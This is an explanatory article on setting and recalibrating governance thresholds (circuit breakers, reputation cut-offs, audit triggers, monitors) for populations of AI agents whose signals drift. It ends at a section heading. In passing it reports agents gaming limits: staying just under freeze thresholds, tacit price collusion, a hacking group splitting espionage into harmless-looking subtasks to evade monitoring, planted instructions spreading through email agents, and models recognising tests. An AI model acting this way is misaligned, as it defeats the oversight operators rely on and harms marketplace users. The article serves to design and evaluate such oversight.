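# Governance thresholds for AI agents when the signals they rely on change over time

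## What is a governance threshold, and what does it take for granted?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that plans a step, carries it out with software tools, checks the result and repeats. When many agents work for or trade with one another, somebody has to decide which to admit, which to inspect and which to stop. A simple way to decide is to set a governance threshold, which is a value of some measured quantity at which a rule takes effect. An operator might freeze any agent whose risk score passes 0.8, or admit only agents with an average rating above four stars.

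The operator normally sets the threshold from past data. The agents then get new models and tools, take on different work and learn from one another, while the threshold stays the same. A threshold that separated good conduct from bad in March may therefore do so poorly in September. Research on this problem comes from statistics, machine learning and financial regulation, plus a small and recent literature on AI agents. Direct evidence about populations of AI agents is scarce, so it matters whether a finding comes from a derivation, a simulation, a measurement on AI systems or the record of human institutions.

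### A marketplace of agents

In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where AI agents hire each other and settle the payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). Ramesh (2026) adds in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* that the agents build lasting reputations there without human involvement. Elsewhere, agents often still deal with people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents that negotiate with the people representing Walmart's suppliers, and presents agents on both sides as a near-term extension.

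Suppose an agent on such a marketplace needs a contract translated and hires a second agent to do it. The translation may contain a clause that the original lacks, or the translator may have passed the client's data to somebody else, and either fault can take weeks to surface. The marketplace operator cannot wait that long, but can see straight away whether the task moved forward, how often the buyer sent the work back, how often an automatic checker rejected it, and how the two sides rated each other. A weighted sum of such observables gives a score. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) builds the score in its simulator, SWARM, in much this way.

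A score like this is a proxy signal, an observable quantity that stands in for a harm or benefit nobody can observe directly. Some proxy signals are soft labels, which are estimated probabilities that an interaction is beneficial. A soft label of 0.6 shows an estimated 40% chance of harm, which a verdict of "safe" would leave out. But freezing and admission are yes-or-no decisions, so even an operator with good soft labels has to choose a cutoff.

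Some harm is not visible in any single interaction, wherever the threshold is set. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 used Anthropic's model Claude to break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. Anthropic's monitoring failed against this tactic. An operator who scores interactions one at a time would have the same problem, so some rules are based on an agent's running record or the whole market instead.

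### Rules that act at a limit

The most familiar such rule is the circuit breaker, which suspends an agent or a market when a signal crosses a threshold. The name and the idea come from stock exchanges, which pause trading when prices move too far.

A reputation cut-off bars agents whose record falls below a limit from entering, or from taking the more sensitive jobs. It depends on agents keeping one identity. Otherwise, as Reid and colleagues point out, an agent with a bad record can return under a new one. Audit triggers are milder. When a case passes a certain value, a person or a slower, more careful checker reviews it before it goes through. A company might require human approval for any purchase above a set sum.

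Collusion alarms apply a limit to a pattern across several agents. Reid and colleagues give the example of retailers whose pricing agents have instructions only to maximise their own margins. Each agent finds that rivals match its price cuts and often follow its price rises, and prices settle well above the competitive level although the agents never message each other. The marketplace can still look for matching price rises among nominally independent sellers and suspend their agents automatically. But it has to decide how closely two price histories must match before it suspends anyone, because two honest sellers with the same wholesaler will also raise their prices together.

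### The Distributional AGI Safety proposal

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes running whole agent economies on rules of this sort. It starts from the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform any task that people routinely perform, will first appear as a network of less capable agents with complementary skills. Safety methods that train and test one model at a time could miss it. The paper recommends keeping the agents inside a market with controlled links to the outside world, an idea taken from the earlier paper *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), and defending that market in four layers: the design of the market itself, minimum safety standards for every agent, live monitoring, and outside regulation such as liability law and insurance.

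Several of the layers use thresholds. Circuit breakers would respond to risk indicators such as a rapid increase in transactions between agents, one group of agents monopolising a resource, or the rate at which new tools appear in the network. A local problem might bring higher transaction costs or slower access for the agents concerned, while a serious one could pause all non-essential activity until the overseers had classified the anomaly. Separate capability limits would quarantine agents, for instance after a sudden spike in benchmark results. Access to the market would depend on reputation. An agent that breached trust could lose its credentials and have its stake (the deposit required before it takes on high-consequence work) frozen. Software would also search the transaction record for circular trades and price-fixing, and logs that nobody can alter would let investigators trace a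 harmful outcome to its source.

Tomašev and colleagues expect no single measure to suffice, so they propose several layers of safeguards and rely on them failing for largely unrelated reasons. Drift can weaken that assumption, since one update to a widely used model can change the signals behind several layers in the same week. They list what a circuit breaker should monitor but give no values at which it should trip. They warn that advanced agents will likely stay just below any static limit, and they want trigger conditions that change and that market participants cannot see. Their proposal is for a future large-scale network, and they acknowledge that many of the measures still need to be developed. Reid and colleagues, who write for organisations deploying agents now, also recommend tiered circuit breakers and concede that "determining thresholds is non-trivial".

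### What a tuned threshold promises

Calibration means using data to set a score or a threshold so that it has a stated meaning. Doing this again later is called recalibration. Suppose the marketplace operator investigates 10,000 past interactions thoroughly enough to learn which ones did harm, then sets the risk score limit so that it flags 5% of the harmless ones. The counts in this table are invented for illustration.

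| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the limit (flagged) | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Below the limit | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| All | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 200 of 10,000, or 2%. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the threshold flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. The remaining 40 are misses. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the threshold flags, here 490 of 9,800, or the intended 5%.

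Only 5% of harmless interactions trigger an alarm, but harmless interactions are so much more common than harmful ones that 490 of the 650 alarms, about three quarters, are false. An operator who freezes every flagged agent will mostly freeze agents for harmless work. Raising the limit would spare many of them but let more harm through.

A risk score can itself be calibrated, meaning that 70% of all interactions that score 0.7 turn out harmful, and likewise for every other value. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, stress that a score is calibrated only with respect to a particular sample. If the base rate differs between two samples, the same score generally cannot be calibrated for both. Calling a risk score "calibrated" is therefore incomplete without saying when and for which population of agents.

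### Three assumptions

An operator who keeps using the 5% and the 80% next month assumes that future signals will resemble the tuning data. As González and colleagues describe, most machine learning makes a more general assumption that old and new cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. Independence is also doubtful for AI agents. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Ten thousand interactions among agents that run on three or four underlying models may therefore provide much less information than ten thousand independent cases would.

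The operator also assumes that a given signal value keeps its meaning. If one in four cases that scored 0.8 during tuning involved harm, the operator expects the same rate among cases that score 0.8 when the rule is in use.

Finally, the operator assumes that agents do not react to the rule. This assumption is safe for a storm warning, because the weather does not depend on the forecaster's threshold, but much less safe for a limit that costs an agent, or the company behind the agent, its income.

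### Kinds of drift

Drift is any change over time in the distribution of the signal or in its relation to harm. A distribution that drifts is non-stationary. The standard kinds of drift differ in what changes and what stays fixed.

In a base-rate shift, the share of harmful cases changes, but harmful and harmless cases each produce the same signals as before. On the marketplace, this happens when somebody registers two hundred more copies of a cheating agent that was already present. Similarly, in an epidemic, the disease causes the same symptoms as before, but more people have it. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that a patient with those symptoms can then be more likely to be ill.

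Under covariate shift, some signal values become more or less common, but the chance of harm at each value stays the same. For example, buyers might start posting harder jobs, so more work comes back for revision and more interactions score near the middle of the scale. An interaction that scores 0.5 is still as risky as before.

In concept shift, the chance of harm at a given signal value changes. For example, a new model might write so fluently that the checker passes its bad translations along with its good ones. A low risk score would then carry a higher chance of harm than before. Similarly, after 2020, lung X-ray patterns that doctors had labelled as bacterial pneumonia might instead be COVID-19.

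Response shift is drift that agents cause by reacting to the rule. For example, an agent might learn that three rejections in a day trigger a freeze, and stop submitting work after the second rejection.

The vocabulary varies widely between fields. González and colleagues list several other names for base-rate shift, including "prior probability shift", "label shift", "target shift" and "global drift". Engineers who monitor deployed models commonly use "feature drift" for a change in the inputs and "concept drift" for a change in outcomes given the inputs, as does *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026).

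These kinds overlap, and the reason is arithmetical. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate. Then the share of flagged cases that are harmful is

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

With the figures in the table, this comes to 0.016 / 0.065, or about 25%. If the base rate rises from 2% to 10% and nothing else changes, the threshold still catches 80% of harmful cases and flags 5% of harmless ones, but the share of flagged cases that are harmful rises to 0.080 / 0.125, or 64%. The same calculation works for a single score value, with d and f as the frequencies of that value among harmful and harmless cases. So a base-rate shift normally changes the chance of harm at a given score, which makes it a concept shift too. The exceptions are score values that are equally common among harmful and harmless cases, which carry no information, and values that occur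 in only one of the two groups. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) contains the same caution in general terms.

Covariate shift can also change the base rate. If half of all interactions have a score at which 1% do harm, and half have a score at which 5% do, the base rate is 3%. If another quarter of all interactions move to the riskier score, the base rate rises to 4%, although the rate of harm at each score is the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference between covariate and base-rate shift "subtle", and it may be even harder to draw on a marketplace. The medical survey confines base-rate shift to problems where the outcome produces the signal, as a disease produces symptoms, but a marketplace score probably mixes both directions of cause. For example, an agent's dishonesty affects its ratings,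 while a difficult task makes both revisions and harmful mistakes more likely.

Distinguishing between the kinds of change is still useful. After a pure base-rate shift, the score separates harmful from harmless work as well as before, and the operator mainly needs to know how common harmful work is now. When the signals of harmful work have changed, the 80% and 5% figures are out of date too.

### Where drift comes from

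All of this can happen without an attack or any unusual event. Companies update the models under their agents, and many agents change on the same day because they share a supplier. According to Reid and colleagues, an organisation cannot see which models its counterparties use unless a shared agreement requires them to disclose it, so an operator without such an agreement may notice an update only when the scores change.

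Tools change as well. Many agents find and call outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the share of tools on MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. An agent that picks its tools from a public directory can behave differently from one month to the next, even if its own code stays the same.

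The operator can cause drift too. If the marketplace installs a stricter checker, rejections increase and risk scores rise for all agents. Honest agents then start to cross a limit tuned to the old checker's verdicts, even though their conduct hasn't changed. New kinds of task have a similar effect, since an amount of revision that is normal for a legal translation would be alarming for a currency conversion.

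The mix of agents also changes as some enter and others leave. OpenClaw, a free framework for building agents, appeared in January 2026 and quickly became the fastest-growing project on the code-hosting site GitHub. Another, Hermes, followed in March. Such releases can bring in agents unlike any in the tuning data, while familiar agents leave after a freeze or for a better offer elsewhere. The agents that stay adapt to their surroundings and to each other's strategies, which is why Reid and colleagues call their behaviour non-stationary even inside a single organisation's system.

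One event can easily cause several kinds of drift. A new model may attract harder tasks, make fewer mistakes on them and make its remaining mistakes harder to detect. The operator sees the scores change immediately but learns about the harm weeks later, if at all. The detection delay is the time between the start of a harmful drift and the alarm. During this delay, the operator keeps using the old threshold to freeze and admit agents.

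## How wrong does a fixed threshold become when the signal shifts?

Until an alarm goes off, the operator does not know the threshold's current error rates. Modeling the scores as two bell curves is enough to show how far those rates can move from their tuned values. Real scores never fit such curves exactly, but the assumption makes the error rates simple to calculate, and the results give a reference for judging measurements on AI monitors.

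### One change at a time

Suppose the risk scores of harmless agents follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Harmful agents' scores are also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation but a mean of 2.5, and one agent in ten is harmful. An operator who wants a 5% false alarm rate sets the threshold at 1.645, which 5% of harmless agents and about 80% of harmful agents exceed. The table shows the error rates when the threshold stays fixed and one thing changes. Its last column is the share of flagged agents that are harmful.

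| Change | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 80% | 64% |
| Harmless mean rises from 0 to 0.5 | 12.6% | 80% | 41% |
| Harmless mean rises from 0 to 1 | 26% | 80% | 26% |
| Harmless standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.5 | 13.6% | 80% | 40% |
| Harmful mean falls from 2.5 to 1.5 | 5% | 44% | 50% |
| Base rate falls from 10% to 1% | 5% | 80% | 14% |

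A shift of half a standard deviation is modest, since nearly a third of harmless agents would still score below the old average. But the false alarm rate depends only on the upper tail of the harmless agents' scores, which falls so steeply that a small upward shift pushes many more of them above the threshold. The relative increase is larger for stricter thresholds. The same shift multiplies a 5% false alarm rate by 2.5, a 1% rate by 3.4 and a 0.1% rate by almost 5.

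A wider spread nearly triples false alarms, a slightly larger increase than the half-unit shift causes, but leaves the average unchanged. On a marketplace, this could happen if buyers began posting both easier and harder jobs than before. An operator who tracked only the mean score would not notice the change.

When harmful agents start to score lower, the threshold misses more than half of them, while the false alarm rate stays at 5%. Total alarms fall from 125 to about 89 per thousand agents. A fall in the base rate of harmful agents from 10% to roughly 5% would produce the same drop, so the operator can't tell from the alarm count alone whether there are fewer harmful agents or the threshold is missing more of them.

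Recalibration repairs some of this. If the mean score of harmless agents has risen by 0.5, raising the threshold by 0.5 brings the false alarm rate back to 5%. But harmful agents' scores have not changed, so detection falls from 80% to 64%. After a rise of a full standard deviation, detection at the restored 5% rate is only 44%. The two groups' scores now overlap more, and no threshold can undo that. If a stricter checker instead adds 0.5 to every agent's score, raising the threshold by 0.5 restores both rates exactly.

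Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The original pair of curves has an AUROC of 0.96. If both groups' scores rise by half a standard deviation, the AUROC is still 0.96, but the fixed threshold now flags 12.6% of harmless agents. A steady AUROC therefore does not show that a threshold still works.

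### Fifty agents in the same round

The 5% rate applies to each agent, and operators usually watch many agents. Suppose 50 harmless agents each receive an independent score in every round. The chance that all 50 stay below the threshold is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. So the rule freezes at least one harmless agent in 92% of rounds, with an average of 2.5 per round. After the half-unit shift, the average rises to 6.3, and only about one round in 850 has no false freezes.

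An operator who wanted a false freeze in only 5% of rounds would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per agent. That requires a threshold of 3.08, which catches only 28% of harmful agents. This threshold is also more sensitive to the signal shifting, because the half-unit shift raises the share of rounds with a false freeze from 5% to 22%.

Independence is a strong assumption for agents that share a model or a supplier. Correlation leaves the average at 2.5 false freezes per round but bunches them together. If the harmless agents' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, about 47% of rounds have a false freeze, compared with 92% if the scores are independent, and those rounds average more than five. With perfect correlation, 95% of rounds have no false freezes, and in the other 5% the rule freezes all 50 agents. This may be the worse case for a circuit breaker, because freezing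 all 50 agents stops the whole market.

The same arithmetic applies to one agent that has many chances to set off an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the example of a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate per check. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one alarm on a safe task is 40% over ten checks and 64% over twenty. If the dependence between checks is unknown, the chance over ten checks could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. The false alarm rate per check therefore does not determine how often a monitor will interrupt a task.

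Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured how much correlation between alarms matters. In his test, one AI agent repeatedly pressed another to reveal a secret, and a monitor checked each of the second agent's calls to its model. Episodes in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 checks. If each check had an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm, about 69% of those episodes would have had at least one. Because alarms clustered, the observed figure was 59%, only a little lower, so halting the agent on any alarm would still have stopped most of the harmless episodes.

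### The threshold that costs least

A 5% false alarm rate is a convention. An operator who can estimate how much harm false alarms and missed detections each cause can use those estimates to set the threshold instead.

Write F for the cost of a false alarm, M for the cost of a miss and b for the base rate. For an agent with score s, let L(s) be the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more common that score is among harmful agents than among harmless ones. Letting the agent continue has an expected cost proportional to b × M × L(s), and freezing it has an expected cost proportional to (1 − b) × F. Freezing is the cheaper choice when

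L(s) > (1 − b) × F / (b × M).

For the two bell curves, L(s) is e raised to the power 2.5s − 3.125. It rises with the score, so the rule comes down to a single threshold:

1.25 + 0.4 × ln[(1 − b) × F / (b × M)].

The 1.25 is the midpoint between the two means, where a score is equally common in both groups. The logarithm moves the threshold away from the midpoint when one kind of agent is rarer or one kind of error is worse than the other.

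If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm and 10% of agents are harmful, the best threshold is about 1.49. If the share of harmful agents falls to 1%, the best threshold rises to 2.44. The distribution of scores within each group hasn't changed, so a threshold of 1.49 still has the same detection and false alarm rates. But it is now too low, because it stops many more harmless agents for every harmful one.

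Suppose the operator leaves the threshold at 1.49 after the base rate falls from 10% to 1%. If each false alarm counts as one unit of loss and each miss as five, the loss per thousand agents is now about 76 units, 68 of them from false alarms. Moving the threshold to 2.44 would reduce the loss to 31, and switching the rule off would reduce it to 50, all from ten misses. So the threshold that was optimal at the old base rate is now worse than having no threshold. If the base rate instead rises from 1% to 10% and the operator stays at 2.44, the loss is about 245 units, nearly all from misses, compared with 139 at 1.49.

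The cost of errors can also drift. If agents start to handle payments twice as large and a miss costs twice as much, the lowest-cost threshold drops by 0.28, even if nobody's behaviour changes.

A similar method is in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that look for cyber-attack requests to Google's Gemini models. It chooses the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of the false alarm rate and the miss rate, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. Such weights are a reasonable way to express priorities, but they implicitly assume a base rate. In the formula above, the weight on false alarms is (1 − b) × F and the weight on misses is b × M. An operator who keeps the weights fixed while attacks become ten times rarer in effect treats each miss as about ten times more important than before.

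Test sets tend to hide the problem because they contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share. One detector they built had a respectable AUROC of 0.88, but they calculated from its measured error rates that, with attacks in 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. The real share of attacks may be lower than 2%. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites data from one large security operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

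### From curated prompts to real users

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on whether real monitors drift by as much as half or a whole standard deviation. It tests five detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to produce what it would normally refuse. Each detector is run on four language models and twelve families of published attacks. Four of the detectors read signals inside the model as it processes a prompt. The fifth, included for comparison, measures only how improbable the text is.

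They set each threshold for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions. Then they applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages that real people sent to a chatbot. For a detector called MTK, the false alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. In the two-curve example, the harmless mean would have to rise by 0.45 to 1.04 standard deviations to produce these rates, so the shifts in the table are realistic.

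Three of the four detectors other than MTK also had false alarm rates above 5% on ToxicChat with all four models, and the worst case was 30.4%. The fourth, HiddenDetect, is one of the detectors that read internal signals. Its rates were steadier, at 2.6% to 9.8%, but with two of the models it caught few attacks at any usable threshold. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%.

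A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, but chance probably doesn't explain most of these false alarm rates. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) gives the planning rule that measuring a false alarm rate p to within a fraction r of its value takes roughly 4 / (r² × p) harmless cases. By that rule, 200 prompts are enough to measure a 5% rate only to within about three percentage points. Tehabsim and colleagues estimated that this imprecision and the limited size of the test sets could together produce rates up to about 9%, and most of their results are higher. They also recalibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, and its false alarm rate on other ToxicChat prompts was lower than with the Dolly threshold, which suggests that the source of the calibration prompts mattered more than their number.

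Part of the gap may arise because MTK and one other detector compare each prompt with a bank of reference examples that includes Dolly prompts. New Dolly prompts therefore get unusually low scores, and a threshold based on them is too low. An operator could make the same mistake by tuning a threshold on tasks much like those used to train the score.

Calibrating on real users' prompts instead brought MTK's false alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. It also lowered detection, as expected from the two-curve example. Average detection across the attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% with the Llama-2 model and from 93.3% to 74.2% with Llama-3. The earlier detection figures were high because the threshold flagged far more harmless prompts than intended.

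Detection can be far lower than the averages and bell curves suggest. With Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.94 on one attack family. Normal curves with that AUROC would give about 72% detection at a 5% false alarm rate, but MTK caught only 11% of the attacks. The attacks were nearly identical in form, so their scores clustered just below the threshold. A slightly lower threshold would have caught them all, while raising the false alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6%. When harmful cases are copies of each other, as they would be if somebody registered two hundred identical cheating agents, a tiny drift in the signal can cause a system that caught nearly all of them to miss almost all of them.

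All four language models are small open ones from 2023 and 2024, so the exact percentages may not carry over to current systems. The attackers did not know about the detectors or adapt to them, which probably makes the detection figures optimistic.

### New work for honest agents

Real users differ from curated prompts in many ways at once. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, changed only the legitimate work, using a multi-agent setting and models from 2026. Three email agents formed a chain, each receiving the previous one's reply. Some emails contained a planted instruction to do a harmless sum and pass the instruction on. Xiao counted a reply as having spread the instruction if the next two agents both carried it out.

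The monitor was DonkeyRail, a public filter that scores a reply by how much of its wording overlaps with earlier emails. Xiao set its threshold using 192 legitimate replies from each of two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, allowing at most three alerts per model, and the filter raised none. Xiao then collected another 192 legitimate replies from each model in the same four broad task categories, but with newly worded requests and differently formatted emails. The filter flagged 15 of Luna's replies (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%).

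The clean result on the first set means little by itself, because Xiao had fitted the threshold to those replies. In an earlier version of the experiment, the calibration and test replies used the same request templates, and the filter raised no alerts on the test replies either. The comparison isn't exact, because the mix of tasks also differed, but it suggests that unfamiliar wording and formats caused the false alarms. Xiao changed the wording and formats together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

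The strict, calibrated threshold also missed 18 of the 19 Luna replies that spread the instruction. The filter's default setting caught 11 of the 19 but flagged 36% of the legitimate test replies. Sol never spread the instruction, so no detection rate can be calculated for it.

Some of this failure has little to do with drift. Half of the legitimate tasks asked the agent to quote an email or reuse a template, which requires copying a lot of text. At the default setting, the filter flagged every quotation and template reply that reproduced its source in full. Wording overlap is a poor proxy for a spreading instruction, and recalibration can only reduce one type of error by increasing the other. Xiao also chose the mix of tasks, so 35.9% is not an estimate for anyone's actual email.

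The false alarm rate is an average over all kinds of harmless cases, so it changes when the mix of those cases changes, even if each case looks the same as before. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of a harder kind. With attacks in 2% of sessions, 11.7% of its alerts would be correct if all harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if all were of the harder kind. An operator whose marketplace began to attract more work that was honest but complicated would see the share of correct alerts fall in this way without any agent behaving worse.

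New tools can cause far larger errors. Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector that learns typical sequences of tool calls. At test time, they hid a growing share of the tool names from it to simulate agents switching to tools absent from its training data. The share of harmless sessions it flagged rose from 4.5% with all tools known to 73.7% with none known. The detector had a placeholder for unknown tools, but the placeholder never appeared in training, so its effect on the score was arbitrary and happened to push scores up.

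That failure had a simple remedy. When the researchers randomly replaced a fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training, the false alarm rate stayed between about 5% and 7% however many tools they hid. Hiding tool names had no effect on a simpler detector that ignored them, and when the researchers moved this detector to a new domain with entirely new tools, its threshold still worked in four cases out of five. But the detector was weak, flagging 28% of harmless sessions to begin with. The sessions were also synthetic, written by a language model, and real agents might leave different traces.

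### Too few cases to set a threshold

Some thresholds miss their target false-alarm rate even before the signal drifts. In one test, Gao set thresholds for monitors that use a model's internal activity to predict whether an agent will follow a planted instruction. He counted a task as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt in ten tries. Two thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks. A third monitor ranked cases well, with an AUROC of 0.92, but caught none of the 38 tasks with an unsafe attempt when its threshold was set for 5% false alarms. Gao treats the test as inconclusive because he had decided in advance to require at least 40 such tasks.

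He also shows that an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps the false alarm rate to 5% or less. With only 59, the operator has to set the threshold at the highest score among them. In another of his tests, only 23 independent cases were available, too few to support even a 10% limit, so the monitor set no threshold. Stricter limits need many more cases. By Berlin's rule, estimating a 1% false alarm rate to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 harmless cases, and a 0.1% rate takes 64,000. A marketplace that gets a few hundred interactions of a new kind each week doesn't have enough to set a strict threshold for them, and by the time it does, the early ones may be out of date.

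The cases used to set a threshold matter too. Raghav set a stricter threshold on the same episodes that had trained his monitor, aiming to halt about 5% of harmless episodes. On new episodes, it halted 29% of the harmless ones. A monitor usually separates the cases it trained on better than new ones, so thresholds tuned on its training cases allow too many false alarms from the first day.

### Changes over time

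Tehabsim and colleagues, like Xiao, moved a threshold from one dataset to another rather than following one system over time. A marketplace might drift less than those datasets differ, or change more slowly. A few measurements show which everyday changes matter.

The signal a monitor relies on can shift with the date, even when nobody has updated anything. Many language models automatically receive the current date in hidden instructions before each conversation. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, trained monitors on the internal activity of one small model, calibrated them to 1% false alarms with one date in those instructions, and then changed only the date. With certain dates in December and January, the monitors missed 3.7% to 4.4% of harmful prompts instead of 2.4%, while false alarms fell slightly. With a date in 1963, they flagged 10% to 12% of harmless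 prompts. The effect at realistic dates was small and appeared only for the dates that changed the model's output most, and the researchers chose which range of model layers to report after seeing the results.

Other routine changes have little effect on a monitor's verdicts. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) varied the numerical precision and batch size with which a server runs a model, both of which slightly alter the model's internal numbers. This changed 0.076% of a monitor's verdicts on prompts and 2.8% of its verdicts while the model was writing. Most of the changes during writing occurred where the model had written different text. Where the text was the same, fewer than 0.2% of verdicts changed. A monitor's verdicts seem to depend much more on what the agents read and write than on server settings, so an operator could reasonably recheck thresholds after a change of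 tasks but not after a change of server settings.

Any long-running agent can drift away from the calibration data just by doing its job, because its record grows over weeks. Kramár and colleagues found that monitors trained on short inputs did not generalise well to long ones. They designed monitors that handle long inputs better, but say that unfamiliar attacks and conversations with many turns remain only partly solved.

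Updating the monitor also changes its scores. Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, reports that teams constantly retrain attack detectors to keep up with new threats, and that this tends to break whatever depends on the scores. A threshold of 0.8 may produce a different false alarm rate after an update, even if the new version is better at ranking. He proposes converting each version's raw scores to a scale with fixed false alarm rates, using fresh harmless cases at every release. On credit card data, the converted thresholds came within 2.3% (in relative terms) of their intended false alarm rates, for rates as low as 0.1%. He tested this on a random split of one dataset, so the result shows that the conversion works when nothing drifts between calibration and use.

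Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested malware detectors, which score computer files instead of agents. With a fixed threshold, one detector flagged 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar developer tools, but 29.9% of those built with tools absent from its training data. This again compares datasets instead of following a signal over time. The detector's AUROC also fell, from almost 1 to 0.958. Normal score distributions with that AUROC would give about 55% detection at a 1% false alarm rate, but this detector caught no malware at false alarm rates of 1% or below. A second detector, which used structural features of the files instead of their raw bytes, kept an AUROC of 0.9996 on the same unfamiliar programs, so the drop depended on what the detector measured.

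## Does the threshold itself change the signal?

A threshold can cause the signal it relies on to drift, which makes the threshold out of date. If an agent loses income for scoring above a limit, its owner has a reason to lower the score, and the easiest way to do that may not reduce harm. This is response shift, which economists described long before AI agents existed.

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern in past data tends to break down when somebody relies on it for control. This is the original form of Goodhart's law. A year later, Robert Lucas made a related argument about the models governments used to compare economic policies. These models summarise how people behaved under past policies, but people choose their behaviour partly in light of the policy, so a new policy changes the relations in the model. For example, past data linked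 higher inflation to lower unemployment, but a government that raised inflation on purpose could not count on that link, because people would come to expect the inflation.

Lucas added that a model can be good at short-term forecasts and still be useless for comparing policies. Similarly, a marketplace's risk score may accurately predict next week's harm under the current limit, but that accuracy is weak evidence about what would happen under a stricter one.

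### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) considers a regulator who cares about a goal but can observe only a proxy for it, and who permits only cases where the proxy passes a threshold. The paper distinguishes four ways the link between proxy and goal can break.

Regressional failure comes from noise and affects every imperfect proxy. Suppose an agent's rating is its true quality plus luck, both normally distributed and equally variable. The expected true quality of an agent rated two points above average is then only one point above average. A stricter admission limit still brings in better agents, but they are also luckier, so their later work will, on average, be worse than their ratings suggest.

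The size of the problem depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that the problem is weak if the noise is normally distributed. But if very large errors are more common than very high merit, the correlation between proxy and goal can turn negative among the top scorers. A marketplace that ranked agents by trading volume could have this problem if an accounting fault occasionally multiplied an agent's volume by a thousand.

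Extremal failure occurs when a relation that holds for ordinary cases breaks down at extreme values. Among typical translation agents, for example, fewer revisions may well mean better work, but an agent with no revisions in a thousand jobs may have buyers who never check.

Causal failure results from the operator's own intervention. Suppose agents with long records rarely do harm because careful owners supervise their agents and keep them running for years. The operator then gives every newcomer a hundred trivial jobs to build up a record. The newcomers' records get longer, but their supervision doesn't improve, so a long record no longer predicts good conduct.

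Adversarial failure involves someone whose goals differ from the operator's. An owner might have two agents hire each other for trivial jobs and exchange five-star ratings. If the operator paid a reward for each harmful agent reported, someone could register harmful agents just to report them. Simulated agents that stay just below the limit for being frozen, and companies that stay just under a legal limit, are also examples.

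Only adversarial failure requires strategic intent. Regressional and extremal failures can arise from selection alone, and causal failure from a mistaken intervention. Selection can also produce behavior that looks strategic. If the operator freezes high-scoring agents and owners replace them with copies of the survivors, harmful agents that happen to score low will multiply, even though nobody has studied the rule to evade it.

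As models have improved, it has become more plausible that they would deliberately change their behaviour in response to a threshold. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) says that adversarial effects were unlikely in its experiments because the models were too weak to manipulate their scores, and that its results might not hold for stronger models. According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the most advanced models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, so a good test score is weaker evidence that a model will behave well in ordinary use.

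### The cost of a cheap disguise

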